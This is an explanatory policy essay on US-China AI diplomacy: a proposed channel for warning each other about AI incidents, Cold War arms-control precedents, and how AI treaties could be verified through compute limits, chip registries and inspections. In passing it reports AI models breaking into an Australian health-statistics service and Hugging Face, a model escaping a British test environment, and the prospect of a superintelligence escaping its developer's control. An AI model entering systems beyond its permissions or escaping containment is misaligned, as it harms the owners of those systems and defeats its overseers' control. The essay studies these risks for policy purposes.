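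Officials may have met quietly, the session may have been delayed, or the governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the session. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the planned talks did not list testing.

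Abiri thinks testing is the right next topic. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the incident channel would have to work

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. A warning from Washington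 would help only if it arrived before Beijing had decided how to respond.

The governments have settled very little of what that would require.

| Part of the channel | What officials have said | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a country's own models | What counts as serious, and whether near misses count |
| Sender | Either government | Which office sends the warning, and how it learns of the incident |
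| Content | Nothing specific | How much technical detail to include |
| Response | Nothing specific | Whether the receiver must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |

A workable trigger would probably be an event that engineers can check, such as a model entering a foreign network without permission or copying itself outside its developer's control. If the threshold is too low, officials will learn to ignore the warnings, and if it is too high, they will hear about an incident only after the damage is visible. Washington has made it harder to agree on a threshold. Under the executive order of June 2026, security agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models need special review, and the United States could hardly share that benchmark with China.

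A government can't warn another about an accident until it knows about it. Companies are likely to notice an accident before their governments do, but even New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting one is too long for a warning meant to prevent retaliation. Bessent's description also implies that the developer's government should send the warning, which does not work well for open-weight models. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in Britain in August, British testers were better placed than Beijing to know about it.

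A useful warning would identify the model and the affected systems, and include whether the model was still running and how to block it. It would not need to include instructions for repeating the break-in. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, although he expects distrust to get in the way.

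The receiver has particular reason for distrust, because a government could launch a cyberattack and then report it as an accident. The receiver might therefore want logs or other evidence that the model had acted without orders. It might still delay retaliation for a few hours while it checked, especially if the sender had already cut the model off. The two governments would need to agree on these steps in advance, since officials have little time to negotiate during a crisis.

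### The cryptography discovery as a test

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that they told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone warned China.

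It is also unclear whether the incident channel would apply to the discovery. No model had escaped or attacked anyone, so this was not the kind of accident Bessent described. But the discovery could matter far more than a break-in at one company, because Chinese systems that use the same algorithms would have the same weaknesses.

Washington would have reasons to stay silent. A detailed warning would help China protect its networks and could show Chinese researchers where to look for weaknesses in American ones. The National Security Agency (NSA) has both offensive and defensive cyber missions, so some of its officials might see a weakness in Chinese systems as an opportunity. Silence would be riskier if Chinese laboratories were close to making the same discovery.

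The public announcement gave Beijing a general warning without the channel. A private message could have added the names of the algorithms, which Washington had the most reason to withhold. The channel is therefore better suited to accidents, which both governments want to contain, than to discoveries that could give one of them an advantage.

### Experts without authority

Both governments would struggle to run the channel even if they trusted each other. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in each capital, where the people who understand frontier models usually aren't the ones who can make decisions about them.

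In Washington, CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI under voluntary agreements that give it no power to stop a release. The NSA has expertise and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. Bessent leads the AI dialogue because it grew out of trade negotiations he already ran. He has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has rarely worked on AI, and his small staff has to coordinate many agencies that want to be involved.

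China divides responsibility differently. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, other ministries handle industry and research, and the security services and the army have their own interests. The foreign ministry represents China at international AI talks but can't direct any of these bodies. He Lifeng is responsible for trade and finance. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do.

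An American warning might therefore reach a trade official in Beijing who could neither judge it nor order anyone to act on it, and a Chinese warning could reach a similar official in Washington. Technical exchanges are also difficult because Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its safety, and American officials can easily see this as an attempt to obtain the technology.

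The Asia Society argued in July that when leaders endorse talks without building institutions to support them, they produce "a channel rather than a process". Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel without announcing who would staff it. The lack of supporting institutions may explain why so few details followed.

This obstacle is political, since either president could put one office in charge and give it technical staff. Asia Society suggests the two sides begin with biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, because neither wants those abilities to spread. Both governments would at least have something to discuss, since the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, and China's AI safety framework covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Cyber incidents are more urgent, but each side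 suspects the other of causing some of them on purpose.

### Why 2026 was different

AI accidents cannot have started the thaw on their own. Beijing announced the dialogue in May, before an OpenAI model entered the Australian system in June and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Mythos model could find long-hidden security flaws may have helped, but both governments had many other reasons to meet.

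The accidents more plausibly shaped what the governments discussed. The idea of an incident channel became prominent in September, and Bessent talked about Hugging Face when he described the plan. He blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in and said that the laboratories could slow down at any time. The accidents had evidently persuaded him that governments should warn each other, but he left restraint to the companies.

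Alarm about AI had also grown in the United States by then. AI employees published their letter on slowing development in July, and Amodei called for a slowdown eight days before the New York talks. This may have made a safety agreement more attractive to Trump, though at home he still settled for a voluntary accord with the companies.

The leaders' friendship made meetings easier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in power. An agreement did not require such a friendship, since Biden and Xi had reached one on nuclear weapons without it. The friendship is also a weak guarantee of stability, because Trump's successor may not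 share it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make the stability last.

Trade bargaining best explains the timing. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls. Trade negotiators restarted the AI talks, and in September the governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. An AI dialogue let both governments show that the relationship was improving without giving up much. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that both sides might start with easier subjects to show results and build trust. He meant farm trade, which he considered much easier than AI, but the same reasoning could explain why they began with a dialogue and a hotline instead of limits on AI.

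The link to trade could also end the talks, though they have survived some friction so far. Xinhua reported that China objected to recent American trade restrictions in a call between He, Bessent and Greer on 6 November. The United States also tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. A collapse of the truce in January would be a harder test. If the AI dialogue continued despite it, that would suggest the two governments value the dialogue for its own sake.

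Xi led China throughout these three years, and the United States and China remained rivals. Most of the changes were political, including a change of American president and shifts in the trade war. But AI also became more capable and caused visible accidents, so technology may have contributed. The record shows that leaders can start and stop talks and warnings without any change in the international system, but we can learn little from it about limits on development, which neither government has offered.

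### Were the promises too cheap to matter?

A sceptic could reply that neither country has given up anything. Neither has promised to delay a model or admit an inspector. The Lima statement and Bessent's version of the Shenzhen pledge may each forbid only something that neither president wanted to do. The United States let the Geneva channel lapse, and could easily do so again.

The sceptic is right that such promises reveal little about intentions. In the earlier trust dilemma with C at 2.5, a state should race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above about 37%. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 45%. Suppose also that a China that was not racing would certainly agree to a dialogue, and that a racing China would agree 95% of the time. After China agrees, Washington's estimate should fall only to

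(0.45 × 0.95) / (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 1) ≈ 44%.

Washington would still race. A frank warning about a Chinese accident would be more informative, because it would embarrass a Chinese company and might reveal what its models could do. If a racing China would send one 20% of the time, and a China that was not racing 60% of the time, the estimate would fall to

(0.45 × 0.2) / (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.6) ≈ 21%.

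That is low enough to make restraint the better choice. The percentages are only illustrative, and a government might send frank warnings about accidents while secretly racing. But a rival would learn more from that government's use of the channel than from its agreement to set it up.

The channel could also help two governments that were certain they were racing. Neither would want an accident to start a conflict, and a warning could prevent retaliation. The promise requires little, so a government can join without risking its position in the race. It still has to decide who will send the warning, and who in the other capital will know what to do with it.

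## What did rivals manage with earlier dangerous technologies?

The incident channel has precedents. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and agreed on how their warships should behave when they met, even though each could have destroyed the other. They failed at more ambitious schemes, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one treaty on a huge scale. Success depended largely on how much each side had to let the other see.

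### Taking uranium out of national hands

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government offered to give them up. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the former public power chief David Lilienthal had studied how to stop other countries from building their own. The LessWrong essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the committee judged ordinary inspections insufficient and proposed that an international agency control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were working.

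The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan for countries to destroy their bombs first and settle the controls later. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their own bomb project while the Americans were still armed, whereas the Soviet plan would have had the Americans disarm relying on a promise. The talks failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

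Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that the US-Soviet failure to agree on international control of nuclear weapons had more causes than it needed. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 Washington had given up whatever hope it once had. They also find that fear of a technology can build broad support for radical schemes, but that some supporters may be cynical, since a leader can safely endorse a plan that he expects the other side to refuse.

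### Agreements that needed no inspectors

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into taking smaller steps than general disarmament. Both had already suggested better communications between leaders, but as part of disarmament plans that were making no progress. The United States proposed adopting such measures separately in December, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries signed the hotline agreement six months later. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

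The hotline agreement made each government responsible for keeping the line working on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. The United States saw no need to list in advance every situation that would justify using it. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, it used the line to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean before Moscow could misread them. The hotline could work without a precise trigger because the people using it commanded the forces involved. A warning about an AI accident has to start with engineers at a company, who need clearer instructions.

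The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. The two sides had argued about inspections for five years, because seismic stations could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. By that spring, Washington wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. He withdrew the offer in July. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he considered inspections a cover for spying. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. They finished in ten days.

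Public fear of radioactive fallout helped, and so did rivalry with China. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China by getting as many other countries as possible to sign. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 to 19.

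The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers kept testing underground for about three decades. Kimball and Boese add that once the most visible harm was gone, the public pressed less for a complete ban. An AI agreement that prevented only the most embarrassing accidents could likewise weaken demands for stricter limits.

At sea, the danger came from the behaviour of individual crews. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying close to an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's whole crew. According to the news site Khabarhub, Moscow apparently worried that its inexperienced officers might start a superpower clash. Naval staffs negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this to their practical approach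 and the lack of publicity.

The agreement bans simulated attacks and requires ships to keep a safe distance, but does not limit the size or weapons of either navy. FAS explains that the two sides report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them. They need no inspectors because a crew knows when another ship has nearly rammed theirs. Incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012).

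The yearly meetings continued in 1980, even though the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and the US Navy counted eight violations in April against one ship, the USS Harlan County. The navy's chief considered postponing the May meeting in Moscow. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went, but refused the lavish hospitality of earlier years. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets had stopped patterns of harassment because the Americans raised them at these meetings.

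Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed a similar agreement with China. He argued that it would flatter a weaker navy, and that most of the harassment came from law enforcement ships and fishing boats, which a deal between navies would not cover. The first objection is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. The second applies to AI, because companies run the models whose accidents the two governments want to report.

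### Inspecting some countries and trusting others

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and five countries that already had them promised to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the first promise. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it, film it and take samples to look for traces of secret work. Los Alamos National Laboratory regards such safeguards as part of the legacy of the Baruch Plan.

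Washington and Moscow could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers and the treaty let them keep their own arsenals. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now. American security guarantees to allies such as Japan and West Germany also helped keep the number down.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has done less to restrain the countries that kept their weapons. It has 191 members, but their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired. The United States has proposed arms talks that would include China, but *2026 NPT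 Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) quotes the Chinese representative as saying that China "has no interest in them". He accused Washington of trying to shift its duty to disarm onto others. A country that is behind may see talks about limits as an attempt to keep it behind.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons and has 187 members, but it has no formal system for checking compliance, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. Governments readily signed the ban because many military officers doubted that germs were useful on a battlefield. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969.

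The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, largely behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some people who had worked in it later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

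Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years trying to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and could expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack. A right to inspect also does little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection at short notice, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none had ever done so.

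### When enough inspection is too much

People often attribute the rarity of arms control to fear of secret cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) considers this explanation incomplete, because a state can show that it is not cheating by allowing inspections. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would notice a violation at once, and the other state could respond just as it would have without a treaty. In the meantime, both states would save the cost of an arms race. This leaves the question of why states refuse such inspections.

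Their answer is that inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. A visit to a military base can show whether it hides a banned missile, and also how best to attack it. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves for the two states, which a cheating state can lose. G is the gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to get it.

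Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. The condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 9, so the chance of detection must be at least 39%. If satellites and spies provide only a 20% chance, the deal also needs inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the more the watching state could gain by attacking. If inspections become too dangerous for the inspected state once the chance of detection exceeds 50%, any level between 39% and 50% will work. If the limit is 30%, no level is both sufficient and safe, and the two states arm even though both would have preferred a deal.

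After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence and needed inspectors to go almost everywhere.

But Washington was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger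 the regime.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors mostly at sites important to Saddam's safety, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war. That may be too confident, since some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, but fuller inspections would have removed the main public argument for invading.

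Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. When the superpowers negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later settled on a narrower system. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had decided that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The treaty, signed in 1987, lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

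Iran may be a current example of the same trade-off. It has not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and in November 2026 it told the agency that it could not discuss inspections under threat of further attack. It also worried that others would misuse information about its programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". A country that feared for its safety and a country that was hiding a bomb programme would both refuse inspectors, so outsiders can infer little from a refusal.

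### How companies came to support the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned about them in 1974, but producers disputed the evidence and lobbied against regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

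DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits in 1986. It had been researching substitutes and thought it could sell them within about five years, but only if regulation made the cheaper CFCs unavailable. American producers also feared that Congress would restrict them alone and leave the market to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. Governments first agreed to halve the use of CFCs and later to end it.

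Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much they produce and trade of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others soon traced much of it to eastern China. The authorities there took action, and emissions fell. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, partly because it restricts trade with outsiders and includes a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered.

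The Montreal Protocol is weak evidence about military rivals, because no country's security depended on products like spray cans. It is better evidence about companies. DuPont supported a rule that bound its competitors, and AI companies may do the same. But DuPont had another product to sell, and AI developers would be in that position only if somebody found a way to build equally useful systems that stayed under human control.

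### Conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases.

| Agreement | Shared fright | Parity or accepted order | Cheap checking | Few key states | Domestic backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | Yes | Weak | Failed |
| Hotline | Yes | Roughly | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Used in crises |
| Test ban | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | At a price | Less fallout |
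| NPT | Yes | Partly | Partly | Two led | Yes | Slowed the spread |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer incidents |
| Biological weapons | Weak | Yes | No | Yes | Divided in Moscow | Broken in secret |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Not at stake | Yes | Few producers | Yes, once substitutes were near | Largely kept |

Several entries are matters of judgement, and seven cases are too few to prove which condition matters most. But fear alone was not enough to produce agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though it came less than a year after Hiroshima, and the test ban succeeded after a crisis in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Fear also fades, which may be why the hotline and the test ban both came within ten months of the Cuban crisis. The AI accidents of 2026 worried officials, but neither Trump nor Xi has yet been through a crisis like Kennedy's.

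The agreements that held differed from those that didn't mainly in how easily each side could check the other's compliance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman explain that a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so no navy had to admit foreign inspectors. Satellites later let rivals monitor each other's missile silos without inspectors, which made the first nuclear arms limits possible in 1972. Small violations could still escape notice, but they would not have changed the balance of power.

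The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most of these issues between themselves. The results were worse when a country outside the agreement mattered. China, for example, did not sign the test ban and exploded its first nuclear bomb a year later.

Leaders often have to make concessions to win domestic backing, as Kennedy did with his generals, but backing can also appear suddenly. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. If so, a new president in Washington or an unsettled succession in Beijing could create an opening for an AI agreement as well as threaten one.

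### Where AI differs

Private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology. This makes agreement harder. A promise between two governments does not bind companies until each government passes a law or issues an order, much as the rules for navies did not bind fishing boats. Companies can lobby against the law, and although they can also help, as DuPont eventually did, governments can't count on it.

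The commercial use of the same systems is a bigger obstacle. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe governments' dilemma of wanting to limit an expensive military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. The interwar powers faced this dilemma with aircraft, since factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and they reached no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that in the 1940s nobody was sure nuclear energy would have much economic value. A limit on AI would cost far more, and inspectors would need access to the most valuable businesses in the world.

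AI agreements are harder to enforce because models can be copied. Inspectors can watch a country cut up a missile, but they cannot be sure it has deleted every copy of a model. The NPT works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and leaves traces. The ease of copying also gives Washington and Beijing a reason to work together against theft, since a model stolen by a third party threatens them both. But the NPT's approach of keeping a technology within a small group fails once a developer publishes a powerful model's weights.

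AI also changes much faster than battleships did. In the earlier example, if a secret programme had a 20% chance of success in each period instead of 10%, and everything else stayed the same, the chance of detection would have to rise from 39% to about 94% to deter cheating. Treaties are slow to adapt. The NPT's members, for example, review it only every five years. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy, because its members can tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty each time.

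Measurement is another difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical quantities that experts can check independently, while no comparable test reliably shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Counting chips or monitoring data centres might partly solve this problem.

Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. But they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so neither side may ever feel it has enough to stop.

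The danger AI poses to its own developer makes agreement easier. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might escape the control of the country that built it and act against that country, which gives the country a reason to hold back even if its rival cheats. Nuclear fallout and ozone loss also harmed the countries that caused them, and both led to treaties that reduced the harm. Scientists could demonstrate those harms by measuring strontium in children's teeth and producing images of the ozone hole. Zaidi and Dafoe warned in 2021 that accident risks from AI could seem subtle or even fantastic by comparison. AI agents have since broken into real computer systems, but the greater danger of a system that nobody can stop is still a forecast that leaders can choose not to believe.

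## Can each side check that the other keeps its word?

Binding limits on AI development depend on verification, because neither government is likely to give up a possible lead for a promise it can't check. Matched domestic rules partly depend on it too, since each country would want evidence that the other enforces its own law. Roussel and colleagues mention a lack of verification as a practical obstacle that could block even a moratorium that would serve both states' interests.

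Checks don't have to be perfect to help. In the earlier example, Washington thought China was 45% likely to be racing, and would hold back only if that estimate fell below about 37%. Suppose that inspections would catch a racing China half the time and never accuse an innocent one. If the inspectors find nothing, Washington's estimate falls to

(0.45 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55) ≈ 29%.

Restraint is then the better choice. Inspections that caught cheating only 30% of the time would be just enough to justify it. A more suspicious government that started out believing there was a 70% chance its rival was cheating would need inspections that caught about three cheats in four.

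Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and checks help only if they reveal a breach in time for the other side to respond before the cheater has won.

### What there is to check

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, needs the same kind of chips. A treaty could limit how many chips a country has, where it keeps them, how large a training run may be, or what people may do with deployed models. It could also require models to pass certain tests before release. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has a similar list, which covers how developers trained a system, what it can do, and whether anyone tested it properly.

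Most verification proposals start with chips, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The RAND study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computing follows the rules and that the country has no large amount of undeclared computing. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker.

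### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, would need

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 2.9 million days. With 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days, and with 10,000 it takes 289. With 1,000 it takes almost eight years.

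A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and satellites can usually find it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that such a site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A thousand chips need only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

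Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but only what is visible from above. They can show that a building is a data centre and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are computing. Electricity records can show that a site draws steady power day and night, but the rival's own utilities hold those records, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. Including smaller sites also greatly increases the number to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

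So at present, a cheat who wanted to finish a run of 10^26 operations within a year would need a site large enough to spot by satellite. But the cheat could try to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to hide. Their 10 MW figure rests on a single public study, however, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

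The bigger problem is that the same capability takes fewer operations every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the number falls by a factor of three a year. If that continued, the time needed to match today's 10^26 run on the same chips would shrink as follows:

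| Chips | Approximate power | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 11 months | 36 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9 years | 1 year |

After four years, a site that looks like a supermarket from above could match the banned run's capability in about five weeks. The treaty would permit the new run because it would use only about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower their limit to that figure and detect much smaller sites.

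Draft agreements propose limits on AI training runs that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban runs above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for 289 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 would occupy 1,000 chips for only 29 days. The highest limit is easier to check, but it allows far more powerful models.

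### Counting the chips

Inspectors would know better what to look for if they knew how many chips were missing. A registry could record each AI chip when it left the factory and whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped it. This is fairly practical for new chips because so few companies make the key parts and equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking at these points technically sufficient today, since governments could halt production as a last resort. Tracking would become harder if China built a chip industry that did not depend on these suppliers.

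Chips already in use are a bigger gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were comparable to H100s, 1% of them could complete the 10^26 run in 289 days. Most are probably scattered among small owners, so a secret project could likely collect far fewer than a million.

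A registry can record where a chip should be, but somebody still has to check that it is there. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a reply that takes 4 milliseconds has covered at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks the United States could introduce in about a year on where chips are, who uses them and what for. They designed these checks for export controls but think the same checks could also help monitor international agreements.

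A full registry would show each country where its rival's computing power was concentrated, giving it a list of targets in a war. Governments might therefore prefer to share totals and let inspectors check a random sample of sites.

### Inspectors in the building

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable". Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and confirm that machines are switched off. But they can't tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it. Inspections are also labour-intensive and leave gaps between visits. The strictest audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

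Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasise in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. If inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden work, they can stay in the building and make sure that nothing runs. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The data centres could reopen once inspectors had instruments good enough to tell the two kinds of work apart.

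Two governments could therefore verify a pause at known sites now, but it would be enormously expensive because the same chips serve paying customers. New verification technology would mainly lower that cost.

Inspectors would also learn about a rival's hardware and security, a trade-off that troubled earlier arms agreements. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms-control inspectors check that governments keep their promises to each other. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could visit OpenAI and DeepSeek, but Washington would still want to know whether Beijing was helping a company deceive the agency. Koopmanschap and Barten leave that problem out of their analysis.

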